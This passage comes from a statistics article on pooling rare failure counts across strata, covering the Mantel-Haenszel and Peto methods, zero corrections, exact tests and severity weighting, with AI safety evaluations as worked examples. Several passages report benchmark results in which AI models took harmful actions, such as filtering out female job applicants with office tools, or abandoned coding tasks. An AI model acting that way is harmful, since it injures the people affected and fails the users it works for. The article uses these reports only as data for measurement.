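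In 2016 they had raised the problem with the Cochrane group responsible. The reviewers replied that they were not statisticians and assumed that RevMan's methods were correct. They also quoted the handbook's statement that RevMan makes the correction "when necessary". According to a later section of the handbook, the Mantel-Haenszel method does not need the correction, but the reviewers could hardly have left it out, because Cochrane required them to use RevMan, which had no uncorrected version.

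The correction may not have changed the review's conclusion. The reviewers found little good evidence for the treatment mainly because all three relevant trials had a high risk of bias. Even the corrected ratio showed a large and statistically significant benefit. Ades and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion may be technically justified, but worry that the underestimate influenced it. Many countries already recommended the antibiotics, partly because of the same trials.

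Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Authors’ reply*, fully agreed with the letter. They noted that the web version of RevMan had recently gained better random-effects methods but still could not run the Mantel-Haenszel method without the correction. When Ades and colleagues asked Cochrane's support team about this, the team said it planned no changes. The 2026 edition of the handbook recommends the uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for some analyses of rare events but still lists it among the methods that RevMan lacks.

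### A comparison of coding agents

The same question arises in an AI evaluation, *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), which compared a single coding agent with a pair of agents sharing a workspace. It counted a run as abandoned if the work scored below 0.3 on an automated quality scale and the run either ended within 200 seconds or left at most two source files. Abandonment is a failure of reliability and not a harm, but the statistics are the same. Three models and four programming tasks made 12 strata. Single agents abandoned 40 of 131 runs and pairs abandoned 5 of 94. The pooled odds ratio was 13.7, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 48.

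Cho and Lee added 0.5 in strata without any abandoned runs so that their plot of each stratum's odds ratio could show an interval. They don't state directly whether they also used the correction in the pooled estimate, but readers can test this on the hardest-to-interpret zeros that the paper reports in full.

Cho and Lee give the counts for all three models on a task that involved building a financial ledger. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agents abandoned 6 of 33 runs and pairs abandoned 0 of 17. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 12 of 35 for single agents and 1 of 17 for pairs, and with GPT-5.4 they were 9 of 17 and 2 of 21. Cho and Lee also repeated the analysis with different limits on the number of source files, which changed some of the counts. The table compares their published odds ratios for this task with ratios recalculated from the counts.

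| Most source files in an abandoned run | Published | Recalculated without 0.5 | Recalculated with 0.5 in single-zero strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| 2 (main analysis) | 11.9 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

All three published figures match the uncorrected calculation, so Cho and Lee did not add 0.5 before pooling these strata. The 12-stratum figure of 13.7 is almost certainly uncorrected too. Subtracting the ledger task from the totals leaves only two runs abandoned by pairs in the other nine strata, so at least seven of those strata had none. Adding 0.5 to them would have moved the pooled ratio toward 1, and it would be surprising if the result were still above the uncorrected 11.9 from the ledger task alone.

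Leaving out the correction was the right choice and made a real difference, but the definition of failure mattered even more here. Raising the limit from one source file to three reduced the uncorrected ratio from 24.2 to 6.3, because it reclassified several runs by pairs of GPT-5.4 agents as abandoned.

Cho and Lee note that the plotted ratios for double-zero strata lie close to 1. With 0.5 added to each count, this shows only that the single agents and the pairs had similar numbers of runs in those strata.

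### Software defaults

The table lists what several programs do before calculating a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio or risk ratio.

| Program | Adds 0.5 by default? | Can the user turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| metafor (R) | No | Already off |
| Stata | Yes | Yes |
| RevMan | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive Meta-Analysis | Yes | No |
| StatsDirect | Yes | Yes, unless every stratum has a zero that makes the ratio 0 |
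| statsmodels (Python) | No | Already off |

metafor does add 0.5 when it calculates the separate ratios for plots, so a plot can show corrected strata above an uncorrected pooled result. A user can also switch on the correction for the pooled estimate, but needs a further setting, "drop00", to remove the double-zero strata first. Without it, metafor would correct those strata too and return 0.899 for the invented data set.

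By default, Stata's *meta esize* adds 0.5 to every count in any table that contains a zero, and the "zerocells" option controls this. Its default random-effects model doesn't use the Mantel-Haenszel method, so the user has to request a common-effect or fixed-effects model to use it. According to Deeks and Higgins, RevMan leaves double-zero studies out when calculating ratios. StatsDirect has an option to "delay" the correction until the pooled odds ratio can't be calculated without it. The StratifiedTable class in Python's statsmodels leaves the counts unchanged unless the user sets "shift_zeros" to true.

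Defaults can change between versions, and an evaluator may not know what an in-house script does. The evaluator can check quickly by entering the eight strata of the invented data set. An odds ratio of 0.567 means the program made no correction, 0.638 means it added 0.5 to the single-zero stratum, and 0.899 means it also corrected the double-zero strata.

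## How accurate is the method when failures are rare?

The accuracy of a Mantel-Haenszel comparison depends mainly on the number of failures, and much less on the number of trials or strata. Most of the evidence below comes from medical statisticians, who tested the method and its alternatives on simulated data with very few events and a known true ratio. The rest comes from one AI benchmark.

### How many failures a comparison needs

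Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally safe and run the same number of trials in each stratum. If failures are rare, each failure is as likely to come from A as from B, like a coin toss. If there are five failures and all come from B, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063. With six, it is 0.031. The test therefore needs at least six failures to reach the usual 5% threshold, and adding strata without failures doesn't change this.

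In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models office tools and asked them to do clearly wrong things, such as filtering out female job applicants. Each model had 6,480 trials. GPT-5.4 never took a harmful action, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 0.08% of its trials, which must mean five trials. The comparison between these two models therefore rests on a 5 to 0 split across 12,960 trials. Even the p-value of 0.063 overstates the evidence for a difference, because the trials are variations on only 108 scenarios and so are not independent.

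The table shows what an evaluator can conclude when A has no failures and both systems have equal numbers of trials. The last column gives the highest risk ratio compatible with the data. This is the value of *R* at which all *k* failures would belong to B 2.5% of the time, so it solves (1/(1 + *R*))ᵏ = 0.025.

| Failures by B (A has none) | Exact two-sided p-value | Upper 95% limit on the risk ratio |
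|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.20 |

If A also fails, the gap has to be larger. The smallest significant splits are then 8 to 1, 10 to 2 and 12 to 3.

Unequal trial counts change these numbers a lot. Suppose A ran six times as many trials as B in every stratum, and we double the one-sided probability to test significance. Two failures would be enough for a significant result if both were B's, but it would take 24 if all were A's. Unequal trial counts also explain why eight failures by B gave a lower limit of 0.29 in the invented data set, where A ran most of the trials in the stratum with the highest failure rates.

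Detecting a moderate difference takes many more failures. If A's true failure rate is half of B's and both systems have the same number of trials, an evaluator needs about 70 failures across the two systems for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 21 failures, as in the invented data set, the chance is about 25%. A non-significant result from a data set of this size is therefore only weak evidence against one system failing twice as often as the other.

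### The chi-square approximation

An evaluator can use the Mantel-Fleiss check to decide whether to trust the chi-square approximation in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. A's expected total must lie at least 5 from both ends of its possible range:

min(ΣE − Σmax(0, *a* + *b* − *m*), Σmin(*a* + *b*, *n*) − ΣE) ≥ 5,

where E is A's expected number of failures in a stratum. When each system has more trials than there are failures in every stratum, the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is the total number of failures. The rule then simply requires each system to have at least 5 expected failures.

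The invented data set passes narrowly, with 6.2 expected failures for B. The 15 failures in stratum 1 contribute only 2.1 of these, because B ran one-seventh of the trials there. If the two systems had run the same number of trials in each stratum, 21 failures would give each system 10.5 expected failures, and ten failures would be enough to pass.

Below the threshold, the approximation can change the conclusion. When failures split 5 to 0 and both systems have the same number of trials, the exact p-value is 0.063. The uncorrected test gives 0.025 and the test with the half-unit correction gives 0.074, so an evaluator who used the uncorrected test would report a difference as significant at the 0.05 level when by the exact test it is not.

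The confidence interval for the ratio is also approximate. For the invented data set, the usual formula gave 0.19 to 1.71. An exact interval, calculated from the probability of each possible split, is about 0.19 to 1.99. Some of the extra width arises because exact intervals are conservative, but the usual formula may also put the upper limit somewhat too low.

### Simulated medical trials

The Cochrane handbook bases much of its advice about rare events on simulations in *Much ado about nothing* (Bradburn, Deeks and colleagues, 2007). The simulations compared the Mantel-Haenszel method (with and without the 0.5 correction), inverse-variance pooling, Peto's method, logistic regression, an exact method and the crude comparison. They used base rates from 0.1% to 10%, true risk ratios from 1 down to 0.2, and both equal and unequal group sizes, according to the literature review *Comparison of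 Pooling Strategies for Meta-Analysis involving Rare Events* (Tobeck, 2025).

Within each of their simulated data sets, every trial had the same base rate, which is unrealistic for categories of harm. Piaget-Rossel and Taffé (2019) also let the base rates vary in *Meta-analysis of rare events under the assumption of a homogeneous treatment effect*. The median base rate was 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10%, and about 95% of the rates in a data set were within a factor of four of the median. Each data set had 20 trials with 50 to 150 treated patients. The control groups were a quarter to four times the size of the treated groups, and the true odds ratio ranged from 0.22 to 4.5. They simulated 10,000 data sets in each of 200 scenarios for the odds ratio.

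The sparsest of these scenarios is quite similar to the invented data set. If each group has about 100 patients, the base rate is 0.5% everywhere, and the treatment has no effect, then an average data set has about 20 events and about 61% of its cells are zero. The invented data set has 21 failures, and 69% of its cells are zero.

*Bias* is the gap between the typical estimate and the true value. Inverse-variance pooling had the largest bias in nearly all of Piaget-Rossel and Taffé's scenarios. The uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel method and a logistic regression had the smallest, whether or not the base rates varied. Leaving out the double-zero trials caused no apparent bias, but adding 0.5 to include them made the Mantel-Haenszel estimates much worse.

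Bradburn and colleagues also found large biases in inverse-variance pooling and in the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio with the 0.5 correction. At base rates below 1%, Peto's method was the least biased, provided the groups were similar in size and the effect was not very large. In other conditions, the uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, logistic regression and the exact method performed best.

The two studies disagree somewhat about large effects. Peto's method still did best in Bradburn and colleagues' simulations with a risk ratio of 0.2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but Piaget-Rossel and Taffé, whose lowest median base rate was 0.5%, found it unreliable for effects of about that size. At 1 in 1,000, one group will often have no events, and the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is then 0 or undefined while Peto's stays finite. Peto's method could therefore have a smaller average error without being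 more informative about the true ratio.

*Coverage* is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. The Mantel-Haenszel intervals for ratios had coverage slightly above 95% in Piaget-Rossel and Taffé's sparsest scenarios, so they were a little wider than necessary. Coverage of the inverse-variance intervals fell below 90% in many scenarios. The evidence on the risk difference conflicts. Deeks and colleagues report in the handbook that all the risk-difference intervals in the 2007 simulations were too wide when events were rare, but Piaget-Rossel and Taffé found coverage slightly below 95% in their sparsest scenarios. It seems safer to assume the interval could be too narrow, because the variance formula for the risk difference assigns no uncertainty to a cell with no failures.

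*Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference. Bradburn and colleagues found that, under the same conditions as before, Peto's method had the most power at event rates below 1% and the risk-difference methods had little. The handbook describes the risk-difference methods as unsuitable for rare events because of this low power. An evaluator may still want the risk difference to show the size of a gap, but it is a poor test of whether a gap exists.

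The ratio between group sizes often varies within an AI evaluation, but in each of Piaget-Rossel and Taffé's simulated data sets it was almost the same in every trial. Simply adding up the totals therefore gave unbiased risk ratios even when the base rates varied, although the intervals were too narrow. In the invented data set, the ratio of A's runs to B's ranges from 1/3 to 6, and adding up the totals reverses the result. The Mantel-Haenszel sums correct for this in theory, but the simulations don't test how well the intervals perform on such data.

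Newer simulations have mostly compared regression models with one another. Tobeck's review cites work by Kulinskaya and colleagues in which the ranking of methods could reverse when the data were simulated from a different model. This is a reason to trust findings that recur across simulation designs, such as the poor performance of inverse-variance pooling, more than any single ranking.

Breslow found that adding more small trials does not remove the bias of inverse-variance pooling. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025) extend this finding in *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models*. They prove that as such trials accumulate, the test becomes almost certain to reject the true value.

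### Peto's method

Peto's method estimates an odds ratio from the two totals in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test:

log odds ratio = Σ(O − E) ÷ ΣV,

where O is A's observed number of failures, E is the expected number and V is the variance used in the test. The standard error is 1/√ΣV. In the invented data set, the estimate is −1.774 ÷ 3.091 = −0.574, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 1.72. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 0.57.

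Peto's method starts from an odds ratio of 1 and takes one step toward the value that best explains how the failures split between the systems. This step is accurate only when the true odds ratio is near 1. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate is also one step from 1 toward nearly the same value, but the ratio of its two sums' expected values equals the true odds ratio, however far that is from 1.

We can calculate the error for rare failures. Let *R* be the true ratio and *s* be A's share of the trials, the same in every stratum. With enough data, the log of Peto's odds ratio settles at

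(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *s*(*R* − 1)).

| True ratio | Peto's result, equal trials | A has six times as many trials | B has six times as many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

If the systems are equally safe, Peto's method gives the correct result whatever the trial counts. If A fails half as often as B and both run the same number of trials, the error is small. At a true ratio of 0.2, still with equal trials, the error is about 6% of B's failure rate, which matches the largest bias Deeks and colleagues report from the simulations. With unequal trials, the same true ratio could come out as 0.08 or 0.41, depending on which system ran more trials. Peto's result for the invented data set is close to the Mantel-Haenszel one partly by luck, because A ran more trials in stratum 1, which exaggerates the gap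 between the systems, and fewer in strata 2 and 3, which shrinks it.

Peto's method is also inaccurate when failures are common. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, one system failed in 11 of 129 environments and the other in 81. The odds ratio is 0.055, but Peto's method gives 0.095.

Peto's method has the advantage of producing an interval even if one system never fails. For a split of 8 to 0 with equal trials, it gives an odds ratio of 0.14, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.54. The upper end is close to the exact limit of 0.59. But 0.14 is also the lowest value the formula can produce with equal trials and rare failures, so a split of 80 to 0 would also give 0.14. The interval would then be 0.09 to 0.21, which would exclude 0.01 even if that were the true ratio.

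Peto's method is reasonable when two systems answer the same prompts and their failure rates are below 1% and differ by a factor of about two or less. It is a poor choice for comparing a new model with a much weaker one.

### Regression and separation

Logistic regression gives each stratum its own base rate and estimates one log odds ratio between the systems. *Statistics in pills* (Efthimiou, 2019) describes its performance with rare events as similar to that of the uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel method. The main advantage of logistic regression is that it can also adjust for other features of a trial, such as the language of the prompt.

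Ordinary logistic regression can be biased when there are many tiny strata, because it estimates a base rate for each one. If every prompt is a stratum and each system answers it once, the estimate converges on the square of the true odds ratio, so a true ratio of 2 would come out as 4. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by taking the number of failures in each stratum as given, which removes the base rates from the calculation. Piaget-Rossel and Taffé instead treated the base rates as draws from a common distribution. That works well if the distribution is realistic, but it again assumes that categories of harm resemble one another.

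All of these regressions have trouble when a system has no failures. Bonás and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the harmful-action rate depended on the language, the type of request and the system prompt, with a separate base rate for each of the 30 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each had no harmful actions in 6,480 trials. For such a model, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 fits the data better than 1 in 1,000, and 1 in a million fits better still. The best estimate on the log-odds scale is therefore minus infinity, and the calculation never converges, a problem called *separation*.

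Bonás and colleagues left these three models out and fitted the regression to the other 27, which had 174,928 trials. Removing ethical instructions from the system prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5 (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1). Dropping the three models did not distort this figure, because they had no harmful actions under either prompt and so were double-zero strata for that comparison. However, the regression does not help someone choose among the safest models, because it omits the three with the best records.

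(The total rates were 2.76% with the ethical instructions and 13.64% without them, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.6. The trial counts were practically equal, so most of the gap between 5.6 and 11.5 probably comes from the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. Some models took harmful actions in more than 40% of their trials, which is far too many for the odds ratio to behave like a risk ratio.)

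Separation is more serious when one of the two systems being compared never failed. With 0 failures against 8, the estimated log odds ratio is minus infinity. Some programs stop at an arbitrary large negative number and report an enormous standard error. The resulting confidence interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which suggests no evidence of a difference, although the exact p-value with equal numbers of trials is 0.008.

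A common remedy, Firth's penalty, keeps the estimate finite by penalizing extreme values. For a split of 8 failures to 0 with equal trials, applying the penalty to the split has the same effect as adding half a failure to each system once, which gives a ratio of 0.5/8.5, or 0.06. The 0.5 correction for zero counts distorts the estimate because it repeats this addition in every affected stratum.

### Exact intervals

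An exact conditional interval contains every ratio that would make the observed split, or a more extreme one, reasonably likely. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, even in small samples, so it is the most dependable choice when one system has no failures or the data fail the Mantel-Fleiss check.

The exact test loses some power. With equal trials and five failures in total, for instance, it can't give a significant result at all, so its false-alarm rate is 0% instead of 5%. The *mid-p* method counts only half the probability of the observed result. A split of 5 to 0 then has a p-value of 0.031 instead of 0.063, but the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. An evaluator should choose between the two methods before seeing the results, since the choice can determine whether a difference is significant.

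### Beta-binomial and Bayesian models

A beta-binomial model assumes that the failure rates in different strata come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of failures in *n* trials then has the variance

*n*μ(1 − μ)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where μ is the average failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same stratum. With 100 trials and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance is about three times as large as it would be if every stratum had the same rate. The model can use double-zero strata and needs no correction for zeros. Efthimiou reports that it performs well in a range of settings when the groups are balanced.

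Mathes and colleagues tested three versions of the beta-binomial model on simulated reviews with event rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. In reviews with a median of three trials and an event rate of 1%, the standard version's 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The version that keeps each trial's two groups together reached about 95%, but it failed to converge in about 12% of the data sets. Power was very low for every method in these small reviews. An inverse-variance method did worse than the beta-binomial models. The study did not test the Mantel-Haenszel method, so its results are no reason to prefer a beta-binomial model to the simpler Mantel-Haenszel ratio.

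More elaborate models don't always fit better, even when their assumptions are true. Li and colleagues added trials with no events to simulated reviews, then fitted one model with structural zeros and one without. The model with structural zeros fitted better in only 54.5% of 16,215 data sets.

A Bayesian model combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which ratios are plausible before anyone sees the results. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (Günhan, Röver and Friede, 2018) proposes using a normal distribution centered on zero as the prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio. Its standard deviation is 2.82, so the odds ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 1/250 and 250. This is a weak assumption, since 95% of the estimates from 37,773 Cochrane data sets were between about 0.14 and 7.8. By the paper's calculation, the prior carries as much information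 as two extra patients in the whole data set, whereas the 0.5 correction adds two patients to every affected trial.

Günhan and colleagues simulated reviews of two, three or five trials, with base rates between 0.5% and 5%. When many trials had no events, maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, was badly biased. The weakly informative prior gave less bias and shorter intervals, and its intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time except at the most extreme effect. A much wider prior, with a standard deviation of 100, did worse. It implies an 89% chance that one group's odds are more than a million times the other's.

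The prior still matters when one system has no failures, because the data are compatible with ratios very close to 0. For a split of 8 to 0 with equal trials, combining the proposed prior with the conditional likelihood gives a median ratio of about 0.03 and an upper 95% limit of about 0.34, compared with an exact limit of 0.59. The limit is lower partly because a ratio of 1/100 is quite plausible under the prior. An evaluator who expects two versions of the same model to be similar should use a narrower prior, which would give a higher limit.

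Efthimiou recommends specifying the main method in advance and checking whether other methods lead to the same conclusion. They do for the invented data set, where the Mantel-Haenszel, Peto and conditional estimates are between 0.56 and 0.59 and all the intervals include 1.

Most of these methods assume that the true ratio is the same in every stratum. In *Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events*, Hodkinson and Kontopantelis compared nine methods, including versions of the Mantel-Haenszel and Peto methods that allow the effect to vary, in 360 scenarios. Coverage and power were inadequate once heterogeneity, their measure of variation between trials, reached 20%.

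If the ratio can vary, a large number of failures is no longer enough. Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*, imagine six trials with 100 patients per group, with no events in any treated group and 20 in each control group. With a common ratio, a split of 120 to 0 would be overwhelming evidence. But if the true ratios can vary without limit, each trial provides little more information than a coin toss about whether the treatment usually helps, and all six would favour the treatment by chance about 1.5% of the time. Gronsbell and colleagues' exact method avoids this problem by assuming that the distribution of true ratios has a single peak, which rules out a treatment that is extremely protective in some trials and extremely harmful in the rest.

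## What does the pooled number mean if the gap between the systems varies across harms?

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on a minor harm and a severe harm, with 500 trials of each system on each harm.

| Harm | System A | System B | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6/500 | 1/500 | 6 | +1.0 |
| Severe | 0/500 | 3/500 | 0 | −0.6 |

The pooled risk ratio is 1.5, so A appears less safe. But if a severe failure counts as ten minor ones, A's weighted total is 6 and B's is 31, and A looks about five times safer. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the gap between the systems varies across the two harms and each calculation weights the harms differently.

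Ten failures are too few to show which system is safer (the 95% interval for the pooled ratio is 0.42 to 5.3). But the two answers would still point in opposite directions if the same failure rates came from a million trials.

### Why the gap is unlikely to be constant

*Homogeneity* is the assumption that the true ratio (or difference) between the systems is the same in every stratum. If it holds, the estimate targets the same number whatever weights are used, and good weights only make it more precise. Otherwise, the weights also determine which number is being estimated, called the *estimand*.

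AI developers write different policies and collect different training data for different harms, and they often add filters for only a few of the most dangerous categories. A new model can therefore improve on one harm and get worse on another. In Anthropic's tests of the bare models, Opus 5 failed 35% more often than Opus 4.8 on disordered eating but equally often on suicide and self-harm.

A constant ratio and a constant difference are also separate assumptions. If B's failure rate varies between strata, both can hold only if the two systems' failure rates are equal within every stratum. Mantel, Brown and Byar (1977) argue in *Tests for homogeneity of effect in an epidemiologic investigation* that a homogeneity test should therefore use the scale on which the analyst expects the effect to be constant, usually the odds ratio.

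Two medical data sets in *A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators* (Noma and Nagashima, 2016) show that a gap can look nearly constant across strata as a difference but not as a ratio, or the reverse. Breast cancer came back less often in women who took tamoxifen, by 3.0 percentage points in one stratum and 3.5 in the other, but the risk ratios were 0.91 and 0.67. In a study of the schizophrenia drug clozapine, current users died at 0.45 times the rate of past users in the younger group and 0.49 times in the older group, but the absolute difference in death rates was more than seven times as large in the older group.

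A constant difference is the less plausible assumption when failures are rare. If B fails in 0.1% of trials on some harm, A's failure rate there can't be half a percentage point lower.

### What the estimates converge to

Let *p* be A's true failure rate in a stratum, *q* be B's, and *w* = *nm*/*N*. Noma and Nagashima prove that, with enough data, the pooled risk difference converges to

Σ*w*(*p* − *q*) ÷ Σ*w*,

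which is a weighted average of the true differences. The pooled risk ratio converges to

Σ*wp* ÷ Σ*wq*,

which is one weighted average failure rate divided by another. It is also a weighted average of the separate risk ratios, but with weights *wq*. In the example, B had a quarter of its failures on the minor harm, and the pooled ratio is 6 × ¼ + 0 × ¾ = 1.5. For the odds ratio, the weights are *wq*(1 − *p*).

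The weights *w* reflect how much information each stratum provides, not how bad a failure is or how often users make that kind of request. Noma and Nagashima concede that the resulting average has no special meaning in epidemiology. However, if A has the same share of the trials in every stratum, *w* is proportional to the number of trials, and the pooled figure is the comparison for the mix of trials the evaluator ran.

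The Mantel-Haenszel estimate is often close to one weighted by stratum size, even when the shares differ somewhat. For tamoxifen, the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio was 0.830, and weighting by the number of patients gave 0.832. For clozapine, the two methods gave differences of 711 and 633 deaths per 100,000 person-years, 12% apart. In the eight-stratum data set, where the shares vary widely, weighting by the number of trials would change the risk difference from −0.27 to −0.33 points and the risk ratio from 0.57 to 0.60.

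Noma and Nagashima found in simulations that the two averages stayed close even when the treatment helped in one stratum and harmed in the other. So the method estimates a recognizable average, but that average may still be useless for a decision. They advise against pooling when the effect varies strongly.

They also conclude that the usual variance formulas for the pooled ratios remain valid without homogeneity. In their simulations for the odds ratio, the estimated standard errors were close to the true ones even when the odds ratio in one stratum was twice that in the other. But each simulated study had 310 people with the outcome, so the simulations are weak evidence about evaluations with only a few failures. Li and Rice (2020), in *Improved inference for fixed-effects meta-analysis of 2 × 2 tables*, however, found that when the effect varies, the conventional intervals are often too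 wide and sometimes too narrow. In the eight-stratum data set, dropping the assumption of a common ratio lowers the standard error of the log risk ratio from 0.56 to 0.52, which is a small change for an estimate this uncertain.

### Two averages for the risk difference

Qiu and colleagues distinguish two estimands for the pooled risk difference. One is the weighted average above, with weights that come from the trial counts. The other is the *average treatment effect*, which is how much the event rate would change if a whole population received one treatment instead of the other. They show that in a randomized trial the Mantel-Haenszel estimate can estimate both, under reasonable limits on how much the difference varies. *The RobinCar Family* (2026), which describes software that includes their variance formula, calls the weighted average less interpretable because it depends on the sizes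 of the strata.

The two estimands need different variances. The number of trials in each stratum is fixed when the target is the average over the strata as tested. If the target is the average over a population, the mix of strata in the sample depends partly on chance, which adds a term equal to the variance of the true differences across strata divided by the total number of trials. Noma and Nagashima state that Sato's variance remains valid even if the true difference varies, but Qiu and colleagues dispute this.

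The extra term applies when prompts are drawn at random from user logs, but not when an evaluator fixes the mix by deciding to run 500 prompts on each harm. The choice of formula barely changes the standard error when failures are rare and the trial counts are equal. In the two-harm example, the pooled difference is +0.2 points. The Greenland-Robins formula, with or without the extra term, gives a standard error between 0.314 and 0.316 points, and so does Sato's formula.

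Small samples are a bigger problem than the choice between these formulas. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* compared ten methods in simulated trials of 30 to 150 patients, with four strata and a 20% event rate in the control group. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test kept its false-alarm rate close to 5% at every sample size. Tests based on the pooled risk difference, with either Sato's variance or Qiu and colleagues', gave too many false alarms in the smallest trials, and their rate came close to 5% only with about 120 patients. Their confidence intervals were also too narrow in small trials. The simulations did not include event rates near zero, where the researchers expect the approximations to break down.

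Glimm explains a similar contrast. If A has the same share of the trials in every stratum, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test and a standard test of the average treatment effect start from the same estimated difference but estimate its variance differently. The standard test uses each cell's own event rate, so a cell with all events or none gets an estimated variance of zero. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines the two groups within each stratum before estimating the variance. Glimm simulated trials of 100 or 200 patients in four or eight strata, with 100,000 data sets per setting and a one-sided target false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The actual rate was 2.30% to 2.62% for the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test and 2.69% to 4.03% for the standard test. The standard test's apparent advantage in power came mostly from these extra false alarms.

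Textbooks usually present the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test as a test for a common odds ratio. Glimm proves that with equal group sizes it is also a valid large-sample test of whether the average difference is zero, however much the difference varies between strata. With unequal groups, the false-alarm rate can be wrong. In an extreme example, the event rate is 30% in every stratum's control group and either 55% or 5% in its treatment group, so the average difference is zero. The test rejects 5% of the time with equal groups, but 8.7% if nine-tenths of the patients receive the treatment.

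This problem mostly disappears when failures are rare. If B fails 1% of the time in every stratum and A fails 2% of the time in half the strata and never in the rest, Glimm's formula gives a false-alarm rate of 5.1%, even when nine-tenths of the trials are on A. The test is therefore a reasonable choice if the evaluator wants to know about the average gap. In the two-harm example, its p-value is 0.53 because A has more minor failures than B but fewer severe ones, and these differences partly cancel.

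### Weights for severity and use

An evaluator who wants the pooled number to reflect harm has to choose the weights. Let *u* be the share of real requests that fall into a category and *s* the cost of one failure there. A's expected harm per request is then

Σ*us*(*a*/*n*),

and B's is Σ*us*(*b*/*m*). Epidemiologists call this kind of calculation with chosen weights *direct standardization*. It works with any trial counts, as long as both systems have some trials in every category.

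The table applies it to the two-harm example. The harm totals are in units of one minor failure, and each row uses the same scale for both systems.

| Weights | A's harm | B's harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures equal | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Severe failures cost 10 times as much | 6 | 31 | 0.19 |
| Same costs, but minor requests are 20 times as common | 120 | 50 | 2.4 |

If both kinds of request are equally common, A does better overall when a severe failure counts as more than 1.67 minor ones. If a severe failure counts as ten minor ones, A does better until minor requests are six times as common as severe ones. Break-even values like these may be more useful than any single weighted total, because people who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on whether they are above or below the break-even value.

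Standardization reduces precision. A weight of 10 multiplies a stratum's contribution to the variance by 100, so a few severe failures can account for most of the uncertainty. In the second row of the table, A's total is 25 units lower than B's, with an approximate 95% interval from 59 lower to 9 higher. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from B's three severe failures.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats A's severe failure rate as exactly zero. With 0 failures in 500 trials, the upper 95% limit for that rate is 0.6%. At 0.6%, we would expect three severe failures from A, which would raise its total from 6 to 36, above B's 31.

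The problem is worse when neither system failed in the stratum that matters most. Suppose stratum 4 of the eight-stratum data set is ten times as serious as the others, and all eight kinds of request are equally common. The weighted failure rates add up to 2.5 points for A and 4.3 for B, with nothing from stratum 4 because neither system failed there. But the upper limit on the failure rate in that stratum is 2.95% for A and 1.24% for B, which would add 29.5 and 12.4 points. Stratum 4 could therefore add more to each system's total than all the other strata combined.

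The Mantel-Haenszel ratio avoids this instability only because it gives such a stratum no weight. Running more trials in the serious categories is a better remedy. If the observed rates in the two-harm example were the true ones, the most precise severity-weighted comparison would use about 6.5 times as many trials on the severe harm as on the minor one. Without those trials, reporting the severe harms separately, with upper limits for each system, seems better than including them only in a weighted total.

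### Testing whether the gap varies

The *Breslow-Day test* is the usual test of homogeneity for odds ratios. It starts from the pooled Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio and calculates how many of each stratum's failures should belong to A if that ratio were true everywhere. If *E* is this expected number and *V* its variance, the statistic is

Σ(*a* − *E*)² ÷ *V*,

with one term per stratum. The analyst compares the sum with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of strata that contain failures.

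In the two-harm example, the pooled odds ratio is 1.50, so A would be expected to have about 4.2 of the seven minor failures and 1.8 of the three severe ones, but it had 6 and 0. The test's terms for the two harms are 1.95 and 4.51, which add up to 6.46 and give a p-value of 0.011. Tarone's version of the test subtracts a correction because the expected numbers don't add up exactly to A's actual total, but here the correction is too small to change the result.

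The chi-square approximation is doubtful with only ten failures, but an exact test is easy to do by hand. If the ratio is the same for both harms and failures are rare, A's six failures should be a random selection from the ten. There are 210 ways to choose six failures out of ten, and only seven of them include no severe failure. The probability is 7/210, or 0.033, and no other possible split is as unlikely, so this is also the two-sided p-value. This is *Zelen's exact test* in its simplest form. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* offers it as an option, and produces the Breslow-Day test along with its other Mantel-Haenszel results. (Mantel, Brown and Byar found a large-sample test that Zelen also proposed to be invalid.)

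The exact test gives evidence that the ratio differs between the two harms, but that evidence would disappear if one failure by each system had been on the other harm. A would then have failed five times on the minor harm and once on the severe one, and B twice on each. The totals would be the same, but the exact p-value would be 0.50.

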